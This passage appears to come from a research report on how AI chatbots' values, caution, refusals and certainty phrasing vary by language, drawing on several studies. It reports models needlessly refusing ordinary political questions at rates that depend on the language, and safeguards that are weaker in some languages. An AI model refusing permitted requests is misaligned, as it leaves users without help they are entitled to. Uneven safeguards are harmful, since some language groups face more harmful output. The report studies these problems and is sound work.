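Each position also reflects the balance between two groups of values, so a language can lean towards warmth because its answers contain more encouragement, fewer corrections, or both. The difference matters to someone who wants feedback, because a missing correction can do more harm than an extra compliment. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. Since candor and execution are not true opposites, a lean towards execution is weak evidence that an answer hid its doubts. In the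 newsletter *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan (2026), a product manager who works on multilingual AI, goes too far in writing that Claude in Indonesian carries out requests without flagging its uncertainty.

### How large the differences are

A conversation's positions on the four axes account for 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values that remained after the controls. That 15% includes variation from any cause, not just language. The axes miss the other 85%, but they still capture far more than the roughly 1.2% (4 ÷ 339) that any four axes would capture if all 339 values varied equally and independently.

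Anthropic gives the models' average positions in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual conversations vary around the overall average. The reported positions range from 0.08 to 0.24. Opus 4.7 has the largest, leaning 0.24 towards caution, while Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.14 the other way, towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Differences between the three models account for about 3% of the variation on that axis.

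Anthropic reports which languages lean furthest and calls the variation meaningful. The model figures help show what such a lean means for users. If Hindi and Russian were as far apart on warmth as those two models are on caution, the Hindi answer would be warmer in about 61 of 100 random pairs. No single user could detect that, but a company serving millions of people in each language would be treating the two groups noticeably differently on average.

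Rankings based on small averages can also be fragile. Because the three models have equal samples, their positions on an axis must add up to about zero. On warmth–rigor, Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 leans 0.10 towards rigor, so Opus 4.7 must lean about 0.07 towards rigor, less than Opus 4.6. Yet in its text, Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 the most rigorous of the three.

With about 15,500 conversations per language, each language's average should be accurate to within about 0.016 standard deviations, provided the conversations are independent of one another. A gap of 0.05 between two languages would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance. Bias is a bigger worry, because a sample this large makes small biases as easy to detect as small real effects, and the numbers alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

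### Whether the language is the cause

Users of different languages did not send Claude the same requests. hilaryan writes that the controls rule this out as an explanation, but controls remove only the differences that the labels record. "Feedback on a business plan" could cover a student's class exercise and a shopkeeper's loan application, which call for different amounts of criticism. If one kind is more common in Hindi and the other in Russian, the gap remains after the adjustment. Controlling for the user's values is also a problem, because in a long conversation some of those values appear only after Claude has answered and may be reactions to what it wrote. Using parallel prompts, with the same request translated into each language, avoids both problems.

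The user's style is a likely source of differences that survive the controls. A person who writes politely and at length may get a politer answer than one who types five blunt words on the same topic. Evidence that chatbots copy style comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, sampled conversations in eight languages and measured how much more often each side used a type of word after the other side had just used it:

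P(reply has the feature | preceding message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

In English, ChatGPT's replies were 21 percentage points more likely than usual to contain a negation, such as "not", when the user's message contained one. Users' replies were 8 points more likely than usual to contain a negation when ChatGPT's message did. Averaged over several types of grammatical word, this increase was about two to three times as large for ChatGPT as for its users in every language tested.

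This makes it plausible that Claude's Hindi answers are warm partly because users write warmly. The evidence is indirect, because Blevins studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, in eight languages that include Russian but not Hindi or Arabic. Some of the matching must also come from subject matter, since a person who asks why a program does not work will naturally get an answer with a "not" in it. Anthropic lists users' tone and style among the possible influences on Claude's values that it has not yet studied.

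### Whether the labels mean the same in every language

Claude labelled the conversations, so a gap between languages may come from labelling errors. If a value were present in half of the conversations in every language, and the labeller wrongly saw it in one in ten of the Hindi conversations that lacked it, the measured Hindi rate would rise from 50% to 55%. For a value that common, five percentage points is 0.1 standard deviations, as large as some of the differences between models. Hindi requires polite verb forms in many ordinary exchanges, and a labeller might mistake them for warmth.

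The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for language bias in the labelling by reviewing labels by hand and by testing the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation is a good check, but the test covered fewer than half of the 20 languages, and translated conversations may lack the idioms and forms of address that could cause labelling errors in real ones. Anthropic does not rule out that some bias remains.

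Anthropic also argues that its method must be measuring something real because the results match what people already thought of the models. Users had remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges a lot, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The Decoder objects that agreement with the company's own descriptions is not an independent check. Even a perfect match would support only the comparison between models, because a labeller could rank three models correctly in every language and still rate all Hindi answers as slightly warmer than they are.

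Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), guidance issued a month later for its conversation-analysis tool, warns outside researchers that Claude's descriptions of groups of conversations are interpretations and that Claude tends to overstate problems. For example, it may label a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". The tool's published accuracy figures come from sorting conversations by topic and do not cover judgments of how a model behaved.

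These warnings apply more to the language study's accounts of how Claude expressed values than to the measurements behind the four axes. The guidance recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and the study's measurements use them. The labeller marked each value as present or absent, so it didn't have to find something in every conversation. The accounts of what warmth or rigor looked like, such as humour in Hindi or requests for evidence in Russian, come from short descriptions that Claude wrote and Anthropic grouped and summarised, so they are better read as illustrations than as counts.

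Outsiders can't simply repeat the study, because the conversations stay on Anthropic's servers. In a pilot project that began in February 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR wrote their own questions for the tool and received summaries and totals, without seeing any conversations. An outside team could partly test the language results the same way, preferably with a labeller from another company.

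### Conversations with other chatbots

Public collections would allow a similar comparison for other chatbots. More than half of the million transcripts in the original WildChat are in languages other than English. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations in 95 languages that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude. Its analyses compare chatbots rather than languages, for example on how fully each chatbot met the user's request.

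Researchers who use these collections often discard conversations in languages other than English. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how chatbots fail their users, uses 100,000 WildChat transcripts, all in English. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), on how users scrutinise answers, combines ShareChat and WildChat but keeps only English exchanges, and only American ones from WildChat. The transcripts would also have weaknesses in a comparison of languages, because people choose which conversations to share, and Hindi speakers may choose differently from Russian speakers.

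### What the differences mean for users

To show why differences between languages could matter, Anthropic imagines a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who each ask Claude what it thinks of the same business plan. One may end up with a better opinion of the plan than the other because Claude framed its assessment differently. The study did not follow any such pair or measure what users believed or did after reading an answer. Anthropic suggests interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, then comparing their replies with the values Claude expressed.

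If the business-plan example is right, a Hindi speaker could lose money because of a weakness that Claude would have pointed out in Russian. Or the Hindi answer might contain the same criticism, phrased as a Hindi-speaking adviser would phrase it, and the reader might understand how serious it is. The axis positions are consistent with both possibilities. The direction of the results is more troubling for Arabic, because an adviser who is deferential, brief and warm would be slow to object. However, languages differ least on the two axes that measure deference and brevity.

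Anthropic writes that it does not yet know how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or it may match Anthropic's intentions better in some languages than in others, perhaps because of uneven training data. Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, includes warmth, caution and honesty but does not specify how they should vary by language. Anthropic says deciding this would require weighing the views of the people who speak those languages, and it does not yet know what they want.

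## Experiments that put the same request in several languages

Experiments that put the same request in several languages avoid the main weakness of Anthropic's study, in which speakers of different languages asked for different things. Researchers have run them with everyday requests, psychological tests, referendum questions and requests that a chatbot should refuse. The language changed the answers in many of these experiments, but the size of the change depended heavily on the model.

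### Claude in six European languages

Baluta, a former examiner at a US government language school, ran the twelve-prompt test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish during one week in April 2026. The test produced 216 answers, 36 per language. French answers were the longest, averaging 266 words, followed by Spanish and Italian at about 239, Romanian at 220, English at 213 and German at 205. Baluta suggests that French speakers may be getting more information, if longer answers are more complete.

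Spelling explains part of the 8.5-word gap in length between English and German answers. When Claude explained neural networks in German, it used single words such as *Lernrate* and *Gradientenabstieg* where English has two ("learning rate", "gradient descent"). Baluta's table of lengths has an empty column for their spread, so readers can't tell whether the gap is larger than the usual gap between two runs in one language. Claude also used lists in 75% of French answers and 64% of German ones, a difference of only four answers (27 against 23).

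The clearest difference in behaviour came from an ambiguous prompt. The user writes that "they said it would be better if we didn't come" and asks what to do, without explaining who "they" are or what the occasion is. In German, Claude asked for clarification in all three runs before giving any advice. In English, it also pointed out the ambiguity, more warmly, and offered to help once it knew more. In French, it acknowledged the feelings involved and then gave general guidance, while in Italian and Romanian it assumed one interpretation and gave practical advice. Baluta's account of the Spanish answers is contradictory. In the results section, Claude chose one interpretation without saying so, but in the discussion section, it laid out several and then asked for more context.

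A German speaker would have to write a second message before getting any help, though the advice might then fit better than advice based on a guess. Baluta attributes the difference to a German preference for precision. That is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact, and if Claude had gone straight to advice in German, someone could have attributed that to German directness.

Three runs are also too few to rule out chance. If Claude asked for clarification half the time in every language, there would still be a 55% chance, or 1 − (7/8)⁶, that it would ask in all three runs in at least one of the six languages. Chance is a less likely explanation for the full pattern across the six languages, but twenty more runs of this prompt would have taken little effort and been far more convincing.

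The differences matter more for the prompt about emotional support, where only the German answers gave the number of a crisis line. The advice was otherwise similar, and in every language Claude recommended listening and asking directly about self-harm. The Italian answers put more stress on staying close to the person and the Spanish ones on accompanying them, but readers of these more affectionate answers had to look up a number themselves. Claude may have left out the number in Spanish, French and English because speakers of those languages live in many countries with different crisis lines. That doesn't explain why the Italian and Romanian answers had no number, since most Italian speakers live in Italy and most Romanian speakers in Romania. The number in the German answers works in Germany, but a reader in Vienna would need a different one.

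Baluta found a different omission in Romanian. When asked how to honour an elderly relative who had died, Claude included none of the Orthodox customs a Romanian adviser might mention, such as the *parastas*, a memorial service, or *coliva*, a dish of sweetened wheat. Baluta thought the answer read like a translated English template. Yet when Claude described a rainy afternoon in Romanian, it compared umbrellas to mushrooms after rain, an image Baluta considers distinctly Romanian. Claude's knowledge of a culture may therefore show in its answers to some kinds of request but not others.

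These are one person's judgements, and official tests on the language scale that Baluta adapted typically use two assessors. Baluta had also written down expectations for each prompt in advance, for instance that Claude would use markedly warmer vocabulary in Italian and Spanish than in German. The answers only partly bore this out. The automatic measure of similarity does little to support the judgements, because it counts shared sequences of letters. By this measure, answers differed most from English on the rainy afternoon and least on the discussion of language itself, probably because European languages share many abstract words of Latin and Greek origin. Baluta recommends repeating the comparison with sentence embeddings.

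### Psychological tests in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang's *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. For each of several psychological measures, the researchers collected 100 answers in English and 100 in Chinese. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes the two traits they studied. Social orientation is independent if a person puts individual goals first and interdependent if the group comes first. Cognitive style is analytic if a person relies on formal logic and explains behaviour by character, and holistic if they rely more on context and intuition. Earlier research had associated independent orientation and analytic thinking with Americans, and interdependent orientation and holistic thinking with Chinese people.

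Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese. The table draws on examples from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* and Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026).

| Task | What the model had to do | Answers in Chinese compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about groups | Rate statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" | More weight on the group |
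| Overlapping circles | Choose the pair of circles that best represents a person's tie to family, friends or colleagues | More overlap |
| Causes of behaviour | Rate how far personality or circumstances explain what someone did | More weight on circumstances |
| Logic puzzles | Judge a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants | More rejections |
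| Expected change | Estimate the chance that, say, two fighting kindergarteners will become lovers as adults | Higher estimates |

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Effect size in that field is usually the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The spread normally comes from differences between people, but here it comes from one model answering the same items repeatedly, and its answers may hardly vary. If its ratings averaged 5.0 in English and 5.2 in Chinese, with a spread of 0.2, the effect size would be 1.0, which psychologists would call large, although the ratings would differ by only a fifth of a point.

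In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Lu, Song and Zhang asked GPT which of two slogans an insurance company should choose. In English it favoured "Your future, your peace of mind", and in Chinese it leaned towards "Your family's future, your promise". The second may well suit customers in Shanghai better, but the model was responding to the language of the request, and a manager who writes in Chinese could be selling insurance in Canada. Users who know about the effect can counteract it. When the researchers added to an English prompt that the model was an average person born and living in China, its answers moved towards those it gave in Chinese.

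In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) tried the tests on eight newer models and found almost no overall effect of language. Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. They used 30 to 60 per experiment, while some of the original tasks had only four. In one experiment, the models estimated how likely a situation was to improve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the language moved the average estimate by 0.005, compared with 0.165 for adding a remark that people often grow and change.

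Individual models' scores did sometimes differ by language. Sun and Wang made about 32 comparisons, one for each model in each of four experiments. Seven were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. But scores were higher in Chinese in four of the seven and lower in three, and GPT's were lower in one experiment and higher in another. The largest difference was in Qwen's ratings of the causes of behaviour, which were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale.

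The new results don't refute the original ones. Sun and Wang used different models and items, and they made the models justify every rating, which may itself change the ratings. Their test on the causes of behaviour also seems to pool ratings of personal and situational causes. If so, a shift from one kind to the other would partly cancel out. On the circle task, ERNIE still answered differently in the two languages, as it had for Lu, Song and Zhang. *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the critique, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions. The effect was probably real in the two models Lu, Song and Zhang tested, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a current chatbot will do.

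### The limits of questionnaires

Sun and Wang's more basic objection is that a scale for collectivism assumes a respondent with a sense of self. A model has no group whose decisions it could respect, so its rating of that statement reflects patterns in its training text. The same objection applies to self-report personality tests, the subject of *Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a 2026 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*. A high agreeableness score in Hindi doesn't show whether a model writes kindly to Hindi speakers, or whether it warns them about a stiff neck.

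A model's answers to a questionnaire may not even predict its answers to other questions on the same subject. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare their views with candidates' views, and then asked leading models to vote on 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of them were closest to centrist parties on the referendums. How far left a model stood on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted (correlation −0.25), though a comparison of only eight models could easily miss a moderate relationship. Still, if general policy questions are an unreliable guide to a model's answers on particular policies, a personality test is unlikely to be a good guide to how it treats a worried parent.

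### Swiss referendums in four languages

The referendums also provided unusually good parallel prompts because the translations were official. The Swiss government publishes a booklet on each federal vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler gave each model the booklet's short summary and told it to answer only yes or no. The table gives the share of referendums on which each model gave the same answer in all four languages, and the range of its yes votes across them.

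| Model | Same answer in every language | Share of yes votes, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46% to 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46% to 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% to 52% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% to 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% to 60% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 40% to 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54% to 94% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% to 82% |

GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 referendums, while Mistral did so on half. Consistency across languages therefore varies by model, which matters to anyone choosing between these two. Llama said yes to 94% of the proposals in Italian and 54% in French. Mistral said yes to 17% in German and 82% in Romansh. After correcting for the number of tests, Barmettler found reliable differences between languages only in Llama and Mistral.

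The percentages are not fully comparable, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer will look consistent however it interprets the question. If Grok had voted at random in each language, at its actual rates of yes and no, its four answers would still have agreed on 61% of the referendums. The same calculation gives 13% for GPT-5.4. Grok's 83% is therefore much less impressive than Qwen's 83%.

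Memorization may also partly explain GPT-5.4's consistency across languages. Its German votes matched the real outcomes 97.9% of the time, and a model that has memorized the outcomes can give the same answer in any language. Barmettler doubts that memorization explains the models' agreement with the voters, because that agreement didn't drop significantly on referendums held after a model's release, but the samples were small. GPT-5.4's consistency on well-documented votes may not extend to questions that nobody has written about.

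Two features of the design make the language effects less certain. Barmettler asked each question once per language at a temperature of zero, which makes the answers repeatable but doesn't show which votes a small rewording would have changed. The title and date of each referendum also stayed in German in all four versions, so the French, Italian and Romansh prompts contained some German.

The differences between the models' French and German answers do not seem to reflect differences in Swiss opinion. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, and a model that had learned their views might answer differently on the same issues. For each of 48 votes, Barmettler compared the gap between the cantons with the gap between the models' French and German answers. He found no significant relationship, though a test with so few votes could have missed a weak one.

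### Refusals in different languages

Another complication is that Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Barmettler left refusals out of the comparison, so Mistral's 82% "yes" rate in Romansh comes from only about 28 answers. If the refusals counted as "no" votes, the rate would fall to about 48%. Leaving them out may also inflate Mistral's consistency score, since on about 20 referendums its answers had to match across at most three languages. Some of the refusals may instead be failures to follow a Romansh instruction to answer in one word, because Barmettler's program also counted any ambiguous or multi-paragraph reply as a refusal.

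Scarce training text doesn't explain the other models' results, though it could explain Mistral's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German prompts and 54% of the Romansh ones. Given the full German booklet, with the arguments for and against, it refused only 13%. Grok refused more often when given more text. On the two longer versions of the booklet, it refused 50% to 73% of the French prompts and 22% to 27% of the German ones, and it rarely refused elsewhere. Barmettler also cites an older comparison by Urman and Makhortykh, in which Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. It is hard to defend refusals that depend on which national language a voter uses, even if refusing political questions may be a reasonable policy.

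Refusal rates also differ by language for requests that a chatbot clearly should refuse. *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (2025) introduced the Multilingual Sensitive Questions and Answers Dataset (MSQAD). A language model wrote the questions from Human Rights Watch news articles on 17 topics, such as children's rights and refugees, and the researchers had them translated into Chinese, German, Hindi, Korean and Spanish. They asked a GPT model for an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to each question, and recorded how often it declined to write the unacceptable one. It declined most often in Hindi, Chinese and Korean, and least often in Spanish and German. On a question about pregnant pupils in Mozambique, for example, it declined in four languages, but wrote in Spanish that schools should expel them and in German that they should stay at home.

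To compare two languages, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores questions that the model refused in both languages or in neither. If it refused b questions only in the first language and c only in the second, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With invented numbers, 60 questions refused only in Hindi and 30 refused only in German give 30²/90 = 10, a clear difference. The researchers compared all 15 pairs of languages on nine topics, and 127 of the 135 comparisons were significant, where chance would produce about seven. The test establishes that a difference exists but does not measure its size, and with many questions even a small one will pass.

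Safeguards can therefore be weaker in some languages than in others. Here they were weaker in Spanish and German, both high-resource languages, so the amount of text in a language is again a poor guide to how strong its safeguards are. Declining was the right response, so the high refusal rate in Hindi is not evidence of excessive caution. A researcher would have to ask harmless questions to find out whether Hindi speakers also meet needless refusals.

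The acceptable answers provide some evidence about whether completeness varies by language. In one example, the model was asked how Malaysia should deal with allegations that refugees had been tortured. It proposed concrete steps in English, Chinese and German but gave a shorter, vaguer answer in Hindi. The researchers also compared embeddings for the whole set and found that, for nearly every pair of languages, answers differed more between the two languages than within one. They interpret the especially large distance between English and the others as a possible sign that the English answers were more detailed. But Xing and colleagues found that even the embeddings of perfect translations differ somewhat. *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* would need a comparison with translated answers to separate that effect from a real difference in content.

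Before releasing a model, developers test whether it refuses harmful requests and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports such tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Through the programming interface, with no hidden instructions, the model refused none of the harmless requests. On Claude.ai, where hidden instructions tell it to take more care, it refused 0.34% of them. The instructions also raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%.

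Anthropic gives a single rate of needless refusals for all seven languages together. A pooled rate of zero means that no language had a needless refusal, but any other rate could hide a gap between languages. If each language had the same number of prompts and every needless refusal on Claude.ai fell in one language, the rate in that language would be seven times the pooled rate of 0.34%, or about 2.4%. For Claude Sonnet 5, an older model with a pooled rate of 1.54%, it would be 10.8%. These are upper limits, and the true gaps are probably much smaller. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, mentions minimal differences among the same seven languages, but only for harmful requests. Publishing the seven rates separately would show whether some languages get more needless refusals than others, and Anthropic must already have the data.

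### Recommending a professional

Recommending a professional is another form of caution. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT-4o read a description of a friend who might be depressed, then rated how depressed the friend was and how likely it was to recommend a therapist. The description was in English half the time and Chinese the other half, and the friend was bilingual and lived in either China or the United States.

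ChatGPT's average likelihood of recommending a therapist was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. Its rating of the friend's depression fell only slightly, from 68.2 to 66.7, which is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The drop also does not seem to reflect what help is available or customary in each country, because where the friend lived had no significant effect on the recommendation.

The experiment shares a questionnaire's weakness to a lesser degree, because a model's estimate of how likely it is to recommend a therapist may not match the advice it writes. Someone who described the same friend in an ordinary message might get that recommendation in both languages, or in neither.

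## How certain the answers sound and how much readers rely on them

Someone who reads "This is definitely a virus" has less reason to check than someone who reads "This may be a virus". Hedges and strengtheners can change what people do, even when two answers contain the same facts. But a hedge that prompts an English reader to check a second source may read as ordinary politeness in Japanese. So counting these phrases, or finding that Claude tends to be candid in Dutch, does not show how much readers of that language will trust an answer.

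### Hedging from doubt and hedging from politeness

Japanese speakers often hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt. Lauwereyns (2000), in *Hedges in Japanese Spoken Discourse*, recorded conversations between 20 pairs of Japanese speakers and studied phrases such as *to omou* ("I think") and *tabun* ("probably"). People hedged when they lacked knowledge, but also to soften a remark, protect themselves or show solidarity. Younger speakers hedged more than older ones and women more than men, so there is no single Japanese norm. Kaneyasu, in *Interactional relevance of linguistic categories*, similarly found that speakers use *daroo*, which grammars usually treat as a sign of conjecture, for various social purposes in conversation.

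Japanese listeners seem to take at least some hedges into account. *Evidentiality in L2 learners and native speakers of Japanese and English*, by Filipović, Brown and Engelhardt, reports a test in which 76 speakers of Japanese, English or both rated how certain a witness sounded, from 1 to 5. They rated statements with "seemed", "apparently" or a Japanese equivalent clearly lower than plain ones, and the groups did not differ reliably. But in every group, between 22% and 32% of the ratings for hedged statements were still 4 or 5, perhaps because some people took the phrases as politeness. The test had only seven hedged statements, and none of them used *to omou* ("I think").

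Translation can also change how certain a phrase sounds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, uses "likely" for a probability above 66%. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked people in Britain and China what probability they thought each IPCC phrase meant. The median for the Chinese version of "likely" was 50% among both students and park visitors. The official Chinese word for "unlikely" meant "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero.

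Better translation would not remove every difference. Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, compared how American accountants and two groups of German-speaking accountants interpreted expressions of uncertainty in accounting standards. One German-speaking group read the expressions in German and the other read them in English. Doupnik and Richter attributed some of the differences in interpretation to translation, but language and culture had a more widespread effect.

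### Certainty phrases in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied the phrases models use to express certainty or doubt and how readers react to them. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to three models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, which was the most accurate, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Models seldom express how sure they are unless asked, so each prompt began with ten sample answers, five expressing certainty and five expressing doubt.

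Three native or advanced speakers per language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers counted phrases rated 1 or 2 as hedges, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 or 7 as strengtheners. The results broadly followed the habits linguists describe. Hedges made up 59% of the phrases in Japanese, but about 9% in French and 4% in English. Strengtheners made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

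Some of this may come from how the raters classified phrases. Four of the five most frequent Japanese hedges contained *to omou* ("I think"), and the fifth was *daroo*. The German and French raters placed *ich denke* and *je pense*, which also mean "I think", in the moderate group. If the Japanese raters had done the same with *to omou*, much of the Japanese hedging would not have been counted.

To measure overconfidence, Rathi and colleagues calculated how often an answer with a strengthener was wrong:

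p(incorrect | strong) = wrong answers with a strengthener / all answers with a strengthener

| Language | GPT-4o answers with a certainty phrase | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, answers with a strengthener |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| French | 89% | 24% | 16% |
| German | 55% | 22% | 15% |
| Japanese | 77% | 23% | 15% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 18% |

A Mandarin reader who trusted GPT-4o whenever it sounded sure would have been misled 18% of the time, compared with 11% for an English reader. Part of this gap exists because GPT-4o was less accurate outside English. If strengtheners had picked out safer answers as well in Mandarin as in English, about 14% of the answers containing them would still have been wrong, so lower accuracy accounts for roughly three of the seven percentage points. The rest may be because GPT-4o used strengtheners in four out of five Mandarin answers,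 which left little room to single out the safest ones.

In some languages, Llama's answers with strengtheners (words that express certainty) were wrong as often as its answers overall. In German, for example, 66% of the larger Llama model's answers were wrong, both overall and among those with a strengthener.

Two problems weaken the comparison between languages. Rathi and colleagues dropped every answer without a certainty phrase, which left most of GPT-4o's French answers but fewer than a third of its English and Mandarin ones (see the first column of the table). The full sets of questions were parallel, but the remaining answers may be to different questions in each language. The Mandarin answers also date from February 2025 and the others from September 2024, and GPT-4o may have changed in between.

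### What bilingual readers relied on

For the second half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke French and English, 45 who spoke German and English, and 45 who spoke Japanese and English. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few hedges to test. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. After each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose either to use the answer or to look it up later. Because the answer itself was missing, people had to decide mostly from the opening words.

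Participants relied on strengtheners (phrases that express certainty) 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. The English figure is an average across the Japanese, German and French speakers, so the percentages reflect differences between people as well as between languages. French speakers reacted to strengtheners in much the same way in French and in English, so their low figure probably has more to do with who took part than with the French language.

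Comparing each person's choices in two languages avoids this problem. German speakers relied on answers with strengtheners less in German than in English. Japanese speakers relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, whichever kind of certainty phrase they saw. So they treated a hedge in Japanese as a weaker reason to check the answer than a hedge in English.

Rathi and colleagues calculate overreliance risk by multiplying how often readers rely on answers with strengtheners (words that express certainty) by how often those answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English, 8.7% in French, 9.5% in German and 11.7% in Japanese. Someone reading an answer with a strengthener in Japanese would be about 1.6 times as likely to accept something false as someone reading one in English.

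However, this product leaves out how often readers see a strengthener. In English, 42% of the phrases were strengtheners, so about 3.1% of the answers with a certainty phrase (0.42 × 7.5%) would be strengthened, wrong and accepted. The same calculation gives about 5.1% in German. In Japanese the figure is at most 4.8%, because no more than 41% of the phrases can have been strengtheners, and it would be lower than the English figure if strengtheners made up less than 27% of the phrases. The product also leaves out wrong answers that carry a hedge, which are the ones a reader who gives hedges little weight is most likely to accept by mistake.

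### How more hedging can leave the risk unchanged

A full calculation adds up the risk from every type of marker:

overreliance risk = Σ P(marker) × P(wrong | marker) × P(reader relies | marker, wrong)

The sum covers hedges, moderate phrases, strengtheners and answers with no marker. The last term depends on the answer being wrong because a reader who sees a whole answer may spot the mistake. Nobody in the geography experiment could do this.

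The example below uses invented numbers and only two types of marker. In each language, the model gives 1,000 answers and gets 200 wrong, but it hedges twice as often in Language 2.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a strengthener | 600 | 200 |
| Wrong | 60 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Wrong and relied on | 48 (80% of the wrong ones) | 18 (90%) |
| Answers with a hedge | 400 | 800 |
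| Wrong | 140 (35%) | 180 (22.5%) |
| Wrong and relied on | 42 (30% of the wrong ones) | 72 (40%) |
| All wrong answers relied on | 90 | 90 |

If readers of Language 2 reacted to each phrase as readers of Language 1 do, they would accept only 70 wrong answers. Their greater trust cancels the benefit of the extra hedging. Four-fifths of the accepted errors in Language 2 come with a hedge. Someone who looked only at strengtheners would miss this and find the two languages almost equally risky, at 8% and 9%.

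Extra hedging also wastes readers' time. If people trust correct answers at the same rates as wrong ones, readers of Language 1 will look up 290 correct answers and readers of Language 2 will look up 390.

Answers with no marker probably make up most of the sum in ordinary use, since models hedge so little unless asked. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier English-only study with models from 2023, found that people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners. They looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. A model that never hedges can therefore mislead people even without using words like "definitely". In the bilingual experiment, people relied on plain statements slightly less in French and German than in English.

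Reliance also changes with experience. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with feedback after each one. In the first 20 rounds, the AI gave one group five wrong answers with strengtheners and another group five correct answers with needless hedges. In the later rounds, when the phrases matched the facts for everyone, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98%, so early overconfidence did more lasting damage than early hedging. The bilingual experiment had no such feedback, so its reliance rates describe first impressions. People who regularly use a chatbot in Japanese may have learned to interpret its phrasing differently.

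### Readers' probabilities in seven languages

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, by Terranova, Birch and Ross, studies how readers interpret expressions of confidence, not how they act on them. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at several levels of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin, and the researchers selected 80 in each language, or 560 in all. Native speakers then marked the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to give its answer. For "I am quite sure", a reader might mark 60% and 90%.

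Readers disagree about what such phrases mean, so Terranova and colleagues summarised the intervals for each phrase with a Beta distribution. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it grows narrower as α + β increases. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30), for instance, both have a mean of 70%, but the second describes a much more precise phrase. If reader i marks the interval from l_i to u_i, and F(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x, the fitted curve is the one that maximises

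Σ log[F(u_i) − F(l_i)]

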